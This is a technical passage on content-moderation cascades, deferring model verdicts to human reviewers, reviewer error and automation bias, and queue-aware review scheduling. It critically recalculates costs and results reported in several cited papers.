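Weighted averages can hide misses too. Kramár and colleagues combine error rates from several test sets, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Their selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, yet it misses 42% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The weights may still be reasonable, because they apply to rates and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. If 0.5% of traffic were harmful, weights of 50 and 5 would make one miss count as much as about 20 wrongful blocks. But readers can't recover the miss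 rate from the average, so they need the separate rates, which Kramár and colleagues also publish.

### Drawing the cost-coverage curve

A platform can compare thresholds by running every stage on a labelled sample, including posts the cascade would normally clear. For each pair of thresholds, it records coverage, total cost, misses and wrongful blocks. Plotting cost against coverage at stage one, with the number of misses marked at each point, gives a cost-coverage curve. The platform can drop any setting that costs more than another and makes more errors of both kinds. To reach a point between two settings, it can choose randomly between them for each post.

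The table gives four invented points for the million posts, including the one above. It assumes that the later stages make no errors and that one fifth of the posts at stage two go to reviewers. The one-fifth share probably overstates the cost at lower coverage, where the additional posts are less suspicious.

| Coverage at stage one | Posts passed on | Misses | Accuracy | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
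| 99.0% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.90% | $1,200 |
| 97.5% | 25,000 | 500 | 99.95% | $2,850 |
| 95.0% | 50,000 | 250 | 99.975% | $5,600 |
| 90.0% | 100,000 | 100 | 99.99% | $11,100 |

Misses fall by a factor of ten from the first row to the last, while accuracy rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The cost per additional harmful post caught rises as coverage falls, from $3.30 for the step from 99% to 97.5%, to $11 for the next step and about $37 for the last. A platform should stop at 97.5% if avoiding a miss is worth $10 to it, but go on to 90% if it is worth $50.

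Jitkrittum and colleagues use a related plot, the deferral curve, which shows error against the share of inputs deferred. If each deferral carries a penalty of c, the best point on the curve is the one with the lowest value of error + c × share deferred. When harm is rare, both plots should show misses separately, because misses then have little effect on overall error, as the accuracy column shows.

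When later stages are imperfect, passing them more posts costs more and eventually increases error. In the cascades that Kramár and colleagues tested, weighted error reached a minimum and then rose as the language model took over prompts that the probe classified more accurately. The best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. But the confidence intervals of most settings overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues also claim a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the curve they cite plots weighted error.

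Such curves are hard to measure when harmful posts are rare. A random sample of 10,000 posts from the example would contain about 50 harmful ones. If stage one passes on 45 of them, its estimated recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Across the full million posts, that interval corresponds to about 200 to 1,100 missed harmful posts. Statistical risk-control methods build a margin for this uncertainty into the thresholds, so stage one passes on more posts.

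Normal operation doesn't fill the gap, because the cascade collects no further verdicts on posts that stage one cleared. Only about one in 1,950 of those posts is harmful, so reviewers would have to read around 19,500 of them at random to find ten misses. This would cost $9,750, more than three times the total cost of the cascade.

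## When a human should review a model's verdict

Once a large model has labelled a post, the system must either act on the label or pay a reviewer to check it. In the three-stage cascade, the thresholds for this step came from known error rates. Without those rates, a platform has to use the model's output to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second, much smaller model to make this estimate. Most of them work at Zefr, which checks whether online videos are suitable to advertise next to.

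### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

The language model gives its verdict as a single number: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for "inconclusive evidence" or 3 for "inconclusive definition". Because the answer is one token, the system can read the probability the model assigned to each alternative. It uses the five most probable tokens to compute the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread widely. It repeats some of these calculations using only the four valid answers. The model also outputs its own confidence rating from 0 to 100, and two other features record whether it answered 2 or 3.

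Answers 2 and 3 describe different problems. A video with no transcript may lack the evidence needed for a decision, while a post that falls between two rules shows that the policy is incomplete. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the policy doesn't cover to revise the guidelines. This makes sense because a reviewer who can see more of the context can supply missing evidence but can only guess at a missing rule. However, the published tests measure how much these answers help predict errors, not whether reviewers agree with the model's stated reason.

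The second model, called a meta-model, uses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Let z be 1 if the language model's verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be the list of features. Training chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

average of (z − w·f − b)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty is useful because several features measure almost the same thing. A calibration step then turns the output into an estimated probability that the verdict is correct. If that probability falls below a threshold, the system escalates the case to a reviewer. Bachar and colleagues also tried having the model reason step by step before answering, but the reasoning raised its confidence without improving calibration, so they left it out of the results.

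The tests of the method used two datasets. One is OpenAI Moderation, the set of English texts on which SafeRoute did worse than the entropy rule. Each pairing of a text with a category of harm counts as a separate case, which gives about 3,500 cases for training and 900 for testing. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, which supplied about 800 training and 300 test cases. The number of wrong verdicts in the test sets was fixed at 150 for text and 45 for video, so the error rates don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary traffic.

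The comparison methods each set a threshold on one signal: the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, or the entropy. One measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On text, the meta-model raised the AUC from 83.6% to 93.5% for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but only from 90.5% to 90.6% for the larger gpt-4o. On video, the meta-model had a lower AUC than the best single signal for six of the nine language models, though the difference was often slight. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the AUC fell from 75.2% to 68.3%.

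### A cost that counts errors twice

For gpt-4o-mini on text, the reported cost is $38 with the meta-model, $132 with the best single signal, and $127 when every verdict is trusted. The meta-model also reduces the number of escalations to 148, from 331 with the best single signal.

Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost as

missed errors × error price + caught errors × (review price − error price) + needless reviews × review price

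A missed error is a wrong verdict that the system trusted, and a caught error is one that it escalated. What a platform would actually pay, assuming that reviewers are always right, is

missed errors × error price + all reviews × review price

The published formula also subtracts the error price for each caught error. This credit would make sense if the cost is relative to always trusting the model, as Bachar and colleagues describe it. But then missed errors should add nothing, because always trusting the model misses them too. The formula charges for missed errors and also credits caught ones, so it appears to count each error twice. Always trusting the model should also cost zero, not $127, because it is the baseline.

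The total can be recovered from the published figures. Always trusting the model costs $127 for 150 errors, so each error costs about $0.847. The paper sets the review price at about 0.64 of the error price, or $0.542, so 148 reviews cost $80.20. The reported cost is lower than this by $42.20, which is the error price multiplied by the number of caught errors minus the number of missed ones. That difference is therefore about 50, and since there are 150 errors in total, the system caught about 100 and missed 50. The total cost is

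$80.20 + 50 × $0.847 = about $122.50

Bachar and colleagues don't publish this total, which is calculated from their rounded figures. Their F1 scores imply that the system caught about 105 errors, which would lower the total to about $118. The saving over always trusting the model is then between 3% and 7%, whereas the reported costs suggest 70%.

A perfect selector would escalate exactly the 150 wrong verdicts, and those reviews would cost $81, so no system could achieve a total of $38 on this test set at these prices. The published formula gives the perfect selector a cost of −$46.

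The table shows the same calculation for every language model tested on text. Each row uses the single signal with the lowest reported cost. Always trusting the model costs $127 in every row.

| Language model | Reported cost, single signal | Reported cost, meta-model | Recalculated total, single signal | Recalculated total, meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | $132 | $38 | $219 | $123 |
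| gpt-4o | $74 | $51 | $175 | $130 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | $69 | $45 | $168 | $143 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | $122 | $77 | $210 | $164 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | $74 | $41 | $168 | $128 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | $97 | $69 | $192 | $162 |
| Qwen3-14B | $98 | $56 | $135 | $147 |

The meta-model still costs less than the single signals for six of the seven language models, mainly because it triggers far fewer unnecessary reviews. For Qwen3-14B, the single signals cost less. However, the meta-model costs less than having no reviews at all only for gpt-4o-mini, while the rounded figures for gemini-2.0-flash-lite are too close to tell.

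On video, the meta-model's recalculated total cost ranges from about $42 to $64, compared with $42 for always trusting the model's verdict. Even by the published costs, the meta-model does no better than the best single signal for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for Llama. For Qwen3-32B and gemini-2.0-flash-lite, its published cost is higher than that of always trusting the verdict.

The double count also affects which cases the system escalates. If reviewers are always right, a review is worth its price when the chance of a wrong verdict exceeds the review price divided by the error price, which is 64%. Minimising the published formula favours a review once that chance exceeds 32%. Reviewing a case between these two thresholds costs more than it is expected to save. A threshold chosen to minimise the actual total would send fewer cases to reviewers and could save more than the table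 shows.

These results depend heavily on how much an error costs relative to a review. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose through undetected errors, and their estimate was less than twice the cost of a review. On the hypothetical platform, a miss costs 20 times as much as a review. At that ratio, if every error were a miss and reviewers were perfect, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost for gpt-4o-mini by more than 60%. But the best single signal would do about as well, because it catches slightly more errors and the extra reviews it needs are cheap relative to misses.

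Bachar and colleagues say that changing the ratio doesn't affect the ranking of methods, but their sensitivity check contradicts their formula. With the escalations held fixed, a higher review price can only raise the cost. Yet for gpt-4o-mini on text, the published values are 78, 38 and 178 at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9. The values for all seven language models on text fall and then rise in this way.

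### Reviewers make mistakes too

All these totals assume that a review always ends in the right decision. If reviewers can be wrong, and all errors cost the same, the two-model rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues applies, and a review is worthwhile only if

P(model wrong) − P(reviewer wrong) > review price / error price

The meta-model estimates only the first probability. In the gpt-4o-mini example, the saving disappears if reviewers are wrong on more than about 4% of the escalated cases, or 7% using the error count implied by the F1 scores.

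Professional reviewers may do better than that on average. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), the source of the video dataset, a senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' labels. The reviewers found 97% of the videos that belonged in a risk category, and 98% of the videos they flagged belonged there. In one case, though, a reviewer cleared a video about a fictional serial killer that all six models had flagged, and the senior colleague agreed with the models. The reviewers' labels serve as the correct answers for most of the dataset, so a test on it can't show how often a second review would be wrong.

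Written abuse seems to be harder to judge. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), researchers re-checked 500 comments that Google's policy reviewers had already labelled. For each policy, at most 2% of the comments labelled as violations appeared to be acceptable. Of the comments labelled acceptable, 8% appeared to break a rule, and the researchers couldn't judge another 15% without seeing the surrounding conversation. The researchers were not trained reviewers, so they may have misjudged some comments themselves.

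Thomas and colleagues also sampled 100 comments for each of four policies on which a language model, Google's PaLM 2, disagreed with the reviewers. They sided with the reviewer in 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the policy, and with the model in 34% to 49%. For hate speech, they sided with the model more often. In one example, the model flagged a comment containing "88", a Nazi code that the reviewer had probably missed. A meta-model trained to treat the reviewers' labels as correct learns that the language model was wrong in such cases and sends similar comments to the people who missed the problem.

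Average accuracy also overstates how well reviewers do on the cases they receive, because escalation selects hard ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a related task, judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. A model researched each of 1,918 sentences with a search engine and produced 50 verdicts on it. The model's confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the most common one. Paid online raters judged the same sentences without help, and their majority vote determined the human verdict on each.

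The raters were right on 80.6% of all sentences. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right on only 71.3%, but the model was right on only 60.5%. Sending those 280 to the raters therefore raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Perfect raters would have raised it to about 93.5%, so assuming that raters make no mistakes would overstate the gain almost fourfold.

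Each majority vote on a hard sentence took five or six ratings on average and raised the chance of a correct verdict by about 11 percentage points. A vote was therefore worth paying for only if an error cost at least nine times as much as the vote. At the price ratio Bachar and colleagues used, none of these reviews would have been worthwhile.

People and models may find the same moderation cases hard. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this pattern. In its experiment, 1,854 American adults and six reasoning models chose which of two posts was more likely to break a platform's content policy. When a case is hard for both, as with the slang that neither expert understood, the model's doubt is a weaker reason for human review.

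### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict can use its work, but may also copy its mistakes. Suppose that reviewers accept the displayed verdict without checking it in a share a of cases, and judge the rest independently. Their gain over the model is then

(1 − a) × (P(model wrong) − P(reviewer wrong))

If the raters in Jain and colleagues' study had copied the model half the time, their 11-percentage-point advantage would have fallen to about 5 points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of having a person involved.

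Jain and colleagues tested nine displays against no assistance on the 280 low-confidence sentences, with a separate group of about 70 raters for each. Only one display significantly improved the overall accuracy of individual ratings. It showed the model's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help.

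The effect of each display depended on whether the model was right. When it was right, the evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy further when the model was right, to 86%, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict shown with a confidence score also misled raters.

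The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote among raters who saw the evidence, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the aided ratings came later and people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a third round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences, and the evidence no longer helped. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than they were without help. A platform therefore can't assume that a display that once helped its reviewers still does.

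A test at Google gave a more favourable result for limited hints. Thomas and colleagues showed reviewers which words in a comment had most influenced the model. Over two weeks, the share of violations that reviewers caught rose by 9 percentage points compared with the previous two weeks, and the share of their flags that were correct rose by 11 points. Review times didn't change significantly. But the test had no control group, the reviewers had opted in, and each period covered only a little over 500 items. Highlighting also gives reviewers a clue to the model's verdict, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that assistance could bias reviewers towards it.

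Showing reviewers a model's findings can change their decisions considerably. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) tested people checking AI-generated product advertisements. One reviewer marked the product as wrong in 50% to 61% of scenes when the models' findings were on screen. On a later pass through the same advertisements with the findings hidden, the same reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first third and 12% in the last. These percentages don't show which marks were correct, and inattention may explain part of the drop, because the reviewer's median time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5 over the second pass. Showing the findings also made reviews longer and more expensive. Across reviewers, the median review took 4.1 minutes with them and 2.9 without, or about $1.40 and $1.00.

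AI assistance can also introduce a bias that reviewers don't otherwise have. *Power Echoes* (2026) studied moderators handling disputes between merchants and consumers. Moderators with AI assistance tended to favour merchants who cited an authority, but the study didn't find this bias among moderators working alone. Several other biases towards merchants persisted with AI assistance.

If a platform trains its meta-model on reviewers' decisions and reviewers copy the language model's wrong verdicts, the data records those verdicts as correct and the language model appears more reliable than it is. Hiding the model's verdict from reviewers in a random sample of cases would give the platform independent labels and let it measure how often reviewers copy.

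### Choosing the expert and the advice together

The best decision-maker for a case can depend on what information each one receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) extends the deferral loss to cover the choice of both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, with "no advice" always an option. The loss combines the expert's error, the expert's fee and the fee for the advice. The Bayes-optimal rule finds the advice option with the lowest expected loss for each expert, then picks the expert whose best option has the lowest expected loss overall.

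The coded post from earlier has a 20% chance of being harmful. Suppose the system can supply a glossary of coded terms for a fee of 0.10. The glossary raises the large model's sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.90, but the reviewer's only from 0.95 to 0.97, because the reviewer already knows most of the terms.

| Decision-maker | Expected cost without glossary | Expected cost with glossary |
|---|---|---|
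| Large model | 1.37 | 0.67 |
| Human reviewer | 0.76 | 0.82 |

A system that chose the expert first would send the post to the reviewer, at 0.76. One that chose both together would send it to the large model with the glossary, at 0.67.

A natural surrogate for training this choice multiplies a smooth loss for the expert by a smooth loss for the advice, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that this product is inconsistent. With exponential losses, it ranks each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are the expert's costs without and with the advice. For the coded post, this gives 1.92 for the large model and 1.58 for the reviewer, so the system picks the reviewer, whose score is lower. The large model's high cost without the glossary raises its score, even though the system would never use it that way.

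A surrogate that scores every pair of expert and source separately is consistent, but it uses the data poorly when many training records lack some of the advice. Montreuil and colleagues therefore use one expert without advice as a reference, since every labelled record shows whether that expert was right. They estimate each pair's error rate when the reference is right and when it is wrong, then average the two, weighted by how often each case occurs. If the reference fails on 20% of cases, and a pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%.

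The measured gains were small. At one setting of the advice fee, the new method had an average cost of 0.576 on a set of factual claims, compared with 0.584 for the surrogate that scores every pair. On fraud data, the averages were 0.253 and 0.258.

Every expert in these tests was a model. In principle, the same rule could decide what to show a human reviewer, treating each display as a source of advice. Showing a verdict the language model has already produced costs almost nothing in fees, but if it sways reviewers towards wrong answers, their error rate rises and the rule avoids showing it. To measure this effect, the platform would need reviews of similar cases with and without the verdict, and would have to keep collecting them as reviewers gained experience.

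## Dividing work among scarce and unequal human reviewers

So far, the hypothetical platform could buy as many reviews as it wanted at 0.50 each. A real platform has a limited number of reviewers on shift, and when they are all busy, new posts wait in a queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

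### What a review costs other posts

When there is a queue, the main drawback of one more review is the delay to the posts behind it. A plain post with a 20% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 2.00 if the platform allows it. If people view the post for ten hours, that loss builds up at 0.20 an hour. Suppose a single reviewer spends three minutes on each post and takes them in order of arrival. Admitting one more post delays every post behind it by three minutes until the queue next empties. If the posts are alike, each delay adds 0.01 to the expected loss. The total added is 0.05 on a quiet night with five posts behind it, but 3.00 in a rush with 300, which is more than the review could save.

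A fixed fee of 0.50 is too high on the quiet night, leaving the reviewer idle, and too low in the rush, so the queue fills with posts that the reviewer will reach too late. Choosing the fee so that average demand matches average capacity doesn't solve the problem. In an extreme example from Lykouris and Weng, average capacity looks sufficient, but all the posts arrive in the first half of the period and all the reviewers work in the second half, after the posts have expired.

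Lykouris and Weng report that platforms typically send a post to review when its estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. These thresholds don't account for the review queue or for how much harm varies among posts with the same estimate. Suppose every post of one type does slight harm, at 0.1 per hour. A threshold rule would send these posts to review because their average is close to zero, but removing them is always right, so reviewing them gains nothing. In a second type, 90% of posts bring a benefit of 2 per hour and 10% do harm of 8. The average is a clear benefit of 1, so a threshold rule would leave these posts up without review, even though reviewing them would prevent an average of 0.8 of harm per hour.

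### Posts, queues and late labels

In Lykouris and Weng's model, time runs in short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. The algorithm has access to the post's type, which stands for whatever features it can extract from the content, but not to the post's cost, which is positive for harmful posts and negative for posts that people benefit from. Posts of the same type can have different costs, but they have the same lifetime, after which nobody views them.

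The algorithm first classifies a new post, either keeping it up or removing it, and then decides whether to add it to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the algorithm also schedules one of the waiting posts for review. The reviewer sees how harmful the post actually is and reverses the classification if it was wrong. Until then the classification stands, so a harmful post left up continues to do harm while it waits. The algorithm also learns from the label the review provides, so a longer queue delays learning too.

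For each type, let O be the average harm per period from keeping its posts up, and R the average benefit lost per period from removing them. The better default has a loss of r, the smaller of O and R. Lykouris and Weng compare the platform with a decision-maker who knows how much harm or benefit each post actually brings, and divide the platform's loss into three parts.

Classification loss arises when the platform has the wrong default for a type, which adds a loss of |O − R| per period. Idiosyncrasy loss comes from unreviewed posts that differ from the rest of their type. Even with the right default, each unreviewed post adds an average loss of r × lifetime. Delay loss comes from the wait before a post is reviewed. A wait of d periods adds an average loss of r × d, up to r × lifetime.

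For the plain 20% post, O × lifetime is 2.00 and R × lifetime is 3.20. If the post goes unreviewed, the loss is 2.00 if the platform keeps such posts up by default, and 1.20 more, or 3.20, if it has wrongly learned to remove them.

### The queue as a price

If the platform already knows the average costs, it can avoid classification loss and only has to balance the other two. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, admits a post if

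β × r × lifetime ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is a constant. Dividing both sides by β shows that the rule charges a fee of Q/β, which rises and falls with the queue. With β = 10, the platform admits plain 20% posts as long as no more than 20 of them are waiting. A post with a 1% chance of harm, whose expected loss is 0.10, gets in only if at most one such post is waiting. The next free reviewer receives the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

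A larger β lets in more posts, which reduces idiosyncrasy loss but lengthens the queue. Lykouris and Weng measure the result against a planner who knows all arrivals and staffing in advance. The planner's reviews are instant, but within each window of up to w periods there can be no more of them than the reviewers on shift could complete. With K types and a longest lifetime of L, BACID's average loss per period exceeds the planner's by at most about

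w/β + β × K × L

leaving out constants and a term that doesn't depend on the lifetime. Setting β to 1/√(K × L) makes this excess grow with the square root of L.

Simpler policies do worse. Suppose that one post arrives in each period and the reviewers can handle one every two periods. The planner reviews half of the posts, so a policy that never uses reviewers has an excess loss of half of r × L. If a policy admits everything, its queue grows by half a post per period until reviewers spend all their time on posts that nobody views any more, and its excess loss is at least a sixth of r × L. If lifetimes become four times as long, these excess losses become four times as large, while BACID's bound only doubles.

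Lykouris and Weng also construct a case in which every deterministic stationary policy has an excess loss of at least √L/6, even if it knows the average costs. BACID's excess loss therefore grows with the lifetime at a near-optimal rate. The total loss can still be large, because the planner in the example also leaves half of the posts unreviewed.

A simulation tested BACID over 500,000 periods with two types of post. On average, 0.6 posts arrived per period, while reviewers could handle 0.45 most of the time and 0.10 during regular shortages. BACID's excess loss stayed close to zero for all post lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, but the excess loss of policies that ignored the queue grew roughly in proportion to the lifetime. One of these policies was given the arrival rates and staffing levels and admitted the planner's share of each type. It probably failed because it used all of the capacity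 on average, leaving no slack for chance bursts of posts.

### Why some reviews should be for learning

In practice, the platform has to learn the average costs from reviews, and reviewers see only the posts that the algorithm admits. The reviewers' labels are called selective labels because they exist only for cases selected for review.

A standard remedy is optimism, in which the algorithm uses the highest value of r consistent with the data for each type, so types with little data look more worth reviewing. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail, using an example with text posts and videos. Half of the texts are harmful, so their r is 0.5 per period. Of the videos, 95% are harmful, but their lifetime is only 1/96 of the texts'. Even with r set to its maximum of 1 for videos, reviewing a video appears to save only 1/48 as much as reviewing a text. The queue of texts is always longer,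 and it is nearly certain that no reviewer ever sees a video.

If the platform knew the costs, it could sensibly leave the videos unreviewed. It would remove them all, be wrong about 5%, and save its reviewers for texts. But without any labels, it estimates the videos' average cost at zero and keeps them up, so each one has an expected loss of 0.95 per period instead of 0.05. Reviewing a video has little value for that video, but its label can improve the decision on every later one, a benefit the optimistic rule doesn't include.

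The learning version of the algorithm therefore has a second queue, which holds at most one post and always gets the next free reviewer. A post enters this queue if the algorithm can't yet tell whether posts of its type should stay up. In a simulation of a similar example, the optimistic rule sent no videos to reviewers, while the version with forced reviews soon learned to remove them. The paper's formulas imply that roughly a hundred video reviews are enough to learn this, while about 38,000 videos arrive.

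The rule uses reviews less efficiently for texts. Because half of the texts are harmful, keeping them and removing them are equally bad, so learning which is better has no value. Yet with the simulation's settings, the algorithm would need over a million text labels before it stopped forcing reviews. This did little harm in the simulation because texts were worth reviewing anyway.

Assigning some reviewers only to produce training labels would also fill the gap, but Lykouris and Weng object that a separate team can't adapt when the number of posts changes and may waste capacity. They extend their algorithm to platforms with very many types of post. When every type has its own queue, most queues are nearly empty, so the fee Q/β is far too low. The extended version counts all waiting posts that take about equally long to review and uses a linear model to apply what it learns about one type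 to similar ones.

All these results assume that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows each type's lifetime, and that the costs within a type don't change over time. Lykouris and Weng leave open how to handle reviewers with different skills.

### Learning who is good at what

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a classifier together with a deferral rule that gives a weight between 0 and 1 to the classifier and to each reviewer. If s is the total weight of those who call a post offensive, the system's estimated probability that it is offensive is

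exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(1 − s))

so it flags the post when s exceeds 0.5. For offensive posts, training raises the weights of those who flagged them, and for harmless posts it lowers the weights of those who did. The weights depend on the post, so one person can count for more in one dialect than in another.

The first moderation test used about 25,000 tweets, including those from Mozannar and Sontag's hate-speech experiments. Keswani and colleagues simulated 20 reviewers, 15 of them less accurate on tweets in African-American English and five less accurate on other tweets. They also trained a version that minimises the loss for whichever dialect group has the higher loss. The table shows average accuracy over 100 sets of simulated reviewers.

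| System | All tweets | African-American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Fixed panel of the most accurate reviewers | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Joint training | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Joint training for the worse-off group | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| The same, with five decision-makers per tweet | 98% | 98% | 97% |

Training for the worse-off group raised accuracy on other tweets by nine points without lowering it on tweets in African-American English. Ordinary joint training should have been able to reach the same solution, so its lower score suggests a problem with the training process.

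The simulated reviewers also made independent errors, which makes groups of them very reliable. With the accuracies Keswani and colleagues chose, a simple majority vote among all 20 would be right on about 98% of the tweets. The trained system reaches that level with five opinions per tweet instead of 20.

Real people were harder to tell apart. Keswani and colleagues paid 170 crowd workers to label 1,471 of the tweets, with about ten workers per tweet. The workers' individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98% and averaged 77%. Joint training reached 85%, compared with 78% for the classifier alone, and the two versions designed for fairness did no better. But a majority vote among the workers, with no learned weights, was about 87% accurate.

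Committees chosen by the system didn't match the classifier until they had about 60 members. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to having too few past answers from each worker. Each worker labelled about 87 tweets on average, which is little evidence of a person's strengths. The 92 workers who did better on tweets outside African-American English were more accurate on them by 8.5 percentage points on average, and the 75 who did better on African-American English were more accurate on it by 7.1 points. A worker equally good at both, with 77% accuracy and 43 tweets in each dialect, would show a difference of about 7 points by chance alone. Much of the apparent specialisation could therefore be noise.

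A reviewer would have to label almost 900 posts in each of two dialects to measure the difference in their accuracy between the dialects with a standard error of two percentage points. At three minutes per post, that would take about 90 hours, and every post would also need a trusted label to check the reviewer's answer against.

### When the reviewers also supply the truth

Platforms often have no trusted labels other than their reviewers' own decisions. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study this situation. Their system treats its combined answer as correct, then raises the weights of reviewers who agreed with it and lowers the weights of those who didn't.

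If most reviewers share a weakness, training the system on its own answers preserves it. Suppose that 75% of reviewers guess on posts in one dialect and are always right in a second, while the other 25% are always right in the first and guess in the second. A system that picks one reviewer at random is right on 62.5% of posts in the first dialect and 87.5% in the second. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on the system's own answers doesn't shrink this 25-point gap. The minority who understand the first dialect often disagree with the combined answer there, so training doesn't make the system more likely to pick them.

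The proposed remedy is to start with outside information about which reviewers suit which posts. A platform could ask its reviewers which dialects they write in, or test them on a small set of posts with trusted labels. One version sets the initial weights from this information and then trains as before. The other keeps blending the information into the weights and gradually reduces its influence.

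They tested both versions with 40 simulated reviewers, 30 of whom knew mainly one dialect and 10 mainly the other. With two suitable reviewers identified for each dialect, the first version correctly classified 82% of tweets overall and 72% in the dialect where it did worse. Random committees of five scored 79% and 66%. Training without any outside information reached about 70% in the worse-served dialect, so the outside information added only about two points there, with a reported spread of five points. The gap between dialects narrowed as the platform identified more suitable reviewers.

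The published results show lower accuracy on tweets outside African-American English, although most of the simulated reviewers were worse at African-American English. The labels were probably swapped. Based on the simulated reviewers' accuracies, a random committee would be right on about 88% of tweets in the dialect most reviewers were better at and 66% in the other. The published scores are 87% and 66%, but with the dialects reversed. The 2022 paper also describes 64% of the tweets as African-American English, while the 2021 paper gives 36%.

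### Keeping the best reviewer from getting everything

A deferral rule based only on skill can send most of the work to one person. Suppose that reviewer A's errors cause an average loss of 0.20 per coded post and 0.30 per plain one, while B's cause 0.80 and 0.40. A is better at both, so for 20 coded and 80 plain posts the rule would give A all 100, for a total expected loss of 28. If each reviewer can handle only 50 posts, a random split raises the expected loss to 38. Giving A the 20 coded posts and 30 of the plain ones, and B the other 50, reduces it to 33.

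The platform can reach the better split by adding a surcharge for each reviewer's time:

cost of reviewer j on post x = expected errors + fee + surcharge for j

With a surcharge of 0.10 for A, the two reviewers tie on plain posts, and A is still much the better choice for coded ones. The platform can divide the plain posts so that neither reviewer has more than 50 posts in total. As in BACID, the surcharge should depend on the queue, but here each reviewer has a separate surcharge that rises as their own queue grows and falls to zero when they are idle.

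Keswani and colleagues (2021) use a simpler method. During training, they randomly ignore each reviewer's answers 20% of the time, which stops the system from relying on one person. This spread the weights more evenly among reviewers in their simulation, but it doesn't cap anyone's workload, so a small group could still receive most of the posts.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, control the total amount of human work. Their system chooses between the classifier alone, one of the reviewers alone, and the classifier combined with one reviewer. Coverage here means the share of cases that the classifier decides alone. Adjusting a fee until coverage reaches a target is difficult, they report, because small changes often push it to 0% or 100%. They instead add a penalty to the training loss:

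b × [max(0, target coverage − average probability of choosing the classifier alone)]²

The factor b grows during training, which increases the penalty for missing the target. Once the average reaches the target, the penalty is zero and training only has to reduce errors.

The target applies to average probabilities, while the system acts on the option with the highest probability. If the system gives 40% to the classifier and 30% to each of two reviewers on every case, the average meets a 40% target for the classifier, but the classifier decides every case. A platform would have to check the share of posts that reviewers actually receive. The penalty also fixes an average over the training data, so it can't adjust during a busy hour.

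The target also doesn't limit any one reviewer's load. In one of the medical image datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, three pathologists were 88%, 91% and 99% accurate, and the system learned to pick the most accurate one. This helps accuracy but would overload that pathologist in practice. A platform could add a similar penalty for each reviewer whose average share exceeds a limit.

On six image datasets, the method was more accurate than earlier ones at every level of coverage tested. In an experiment with simulated experts, going from two experts to three raised accuracy considerably because the third knew the categories that the first two didn't. Adding more, up to 50, brought little further benefit. In content moderation, additional reviewers with the same skills may not improve decisions, but they would still shorten the queue.

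### When a second opinion repays its fee

A platform can ask several reviewers about the same post and combine their answers. In top-k deferral, it asks the k reviewers that the deferral rule ranks highest. Keswani and colleagues tested a similar method with committees of five, but their system draws the members at random in proportion to their weights.

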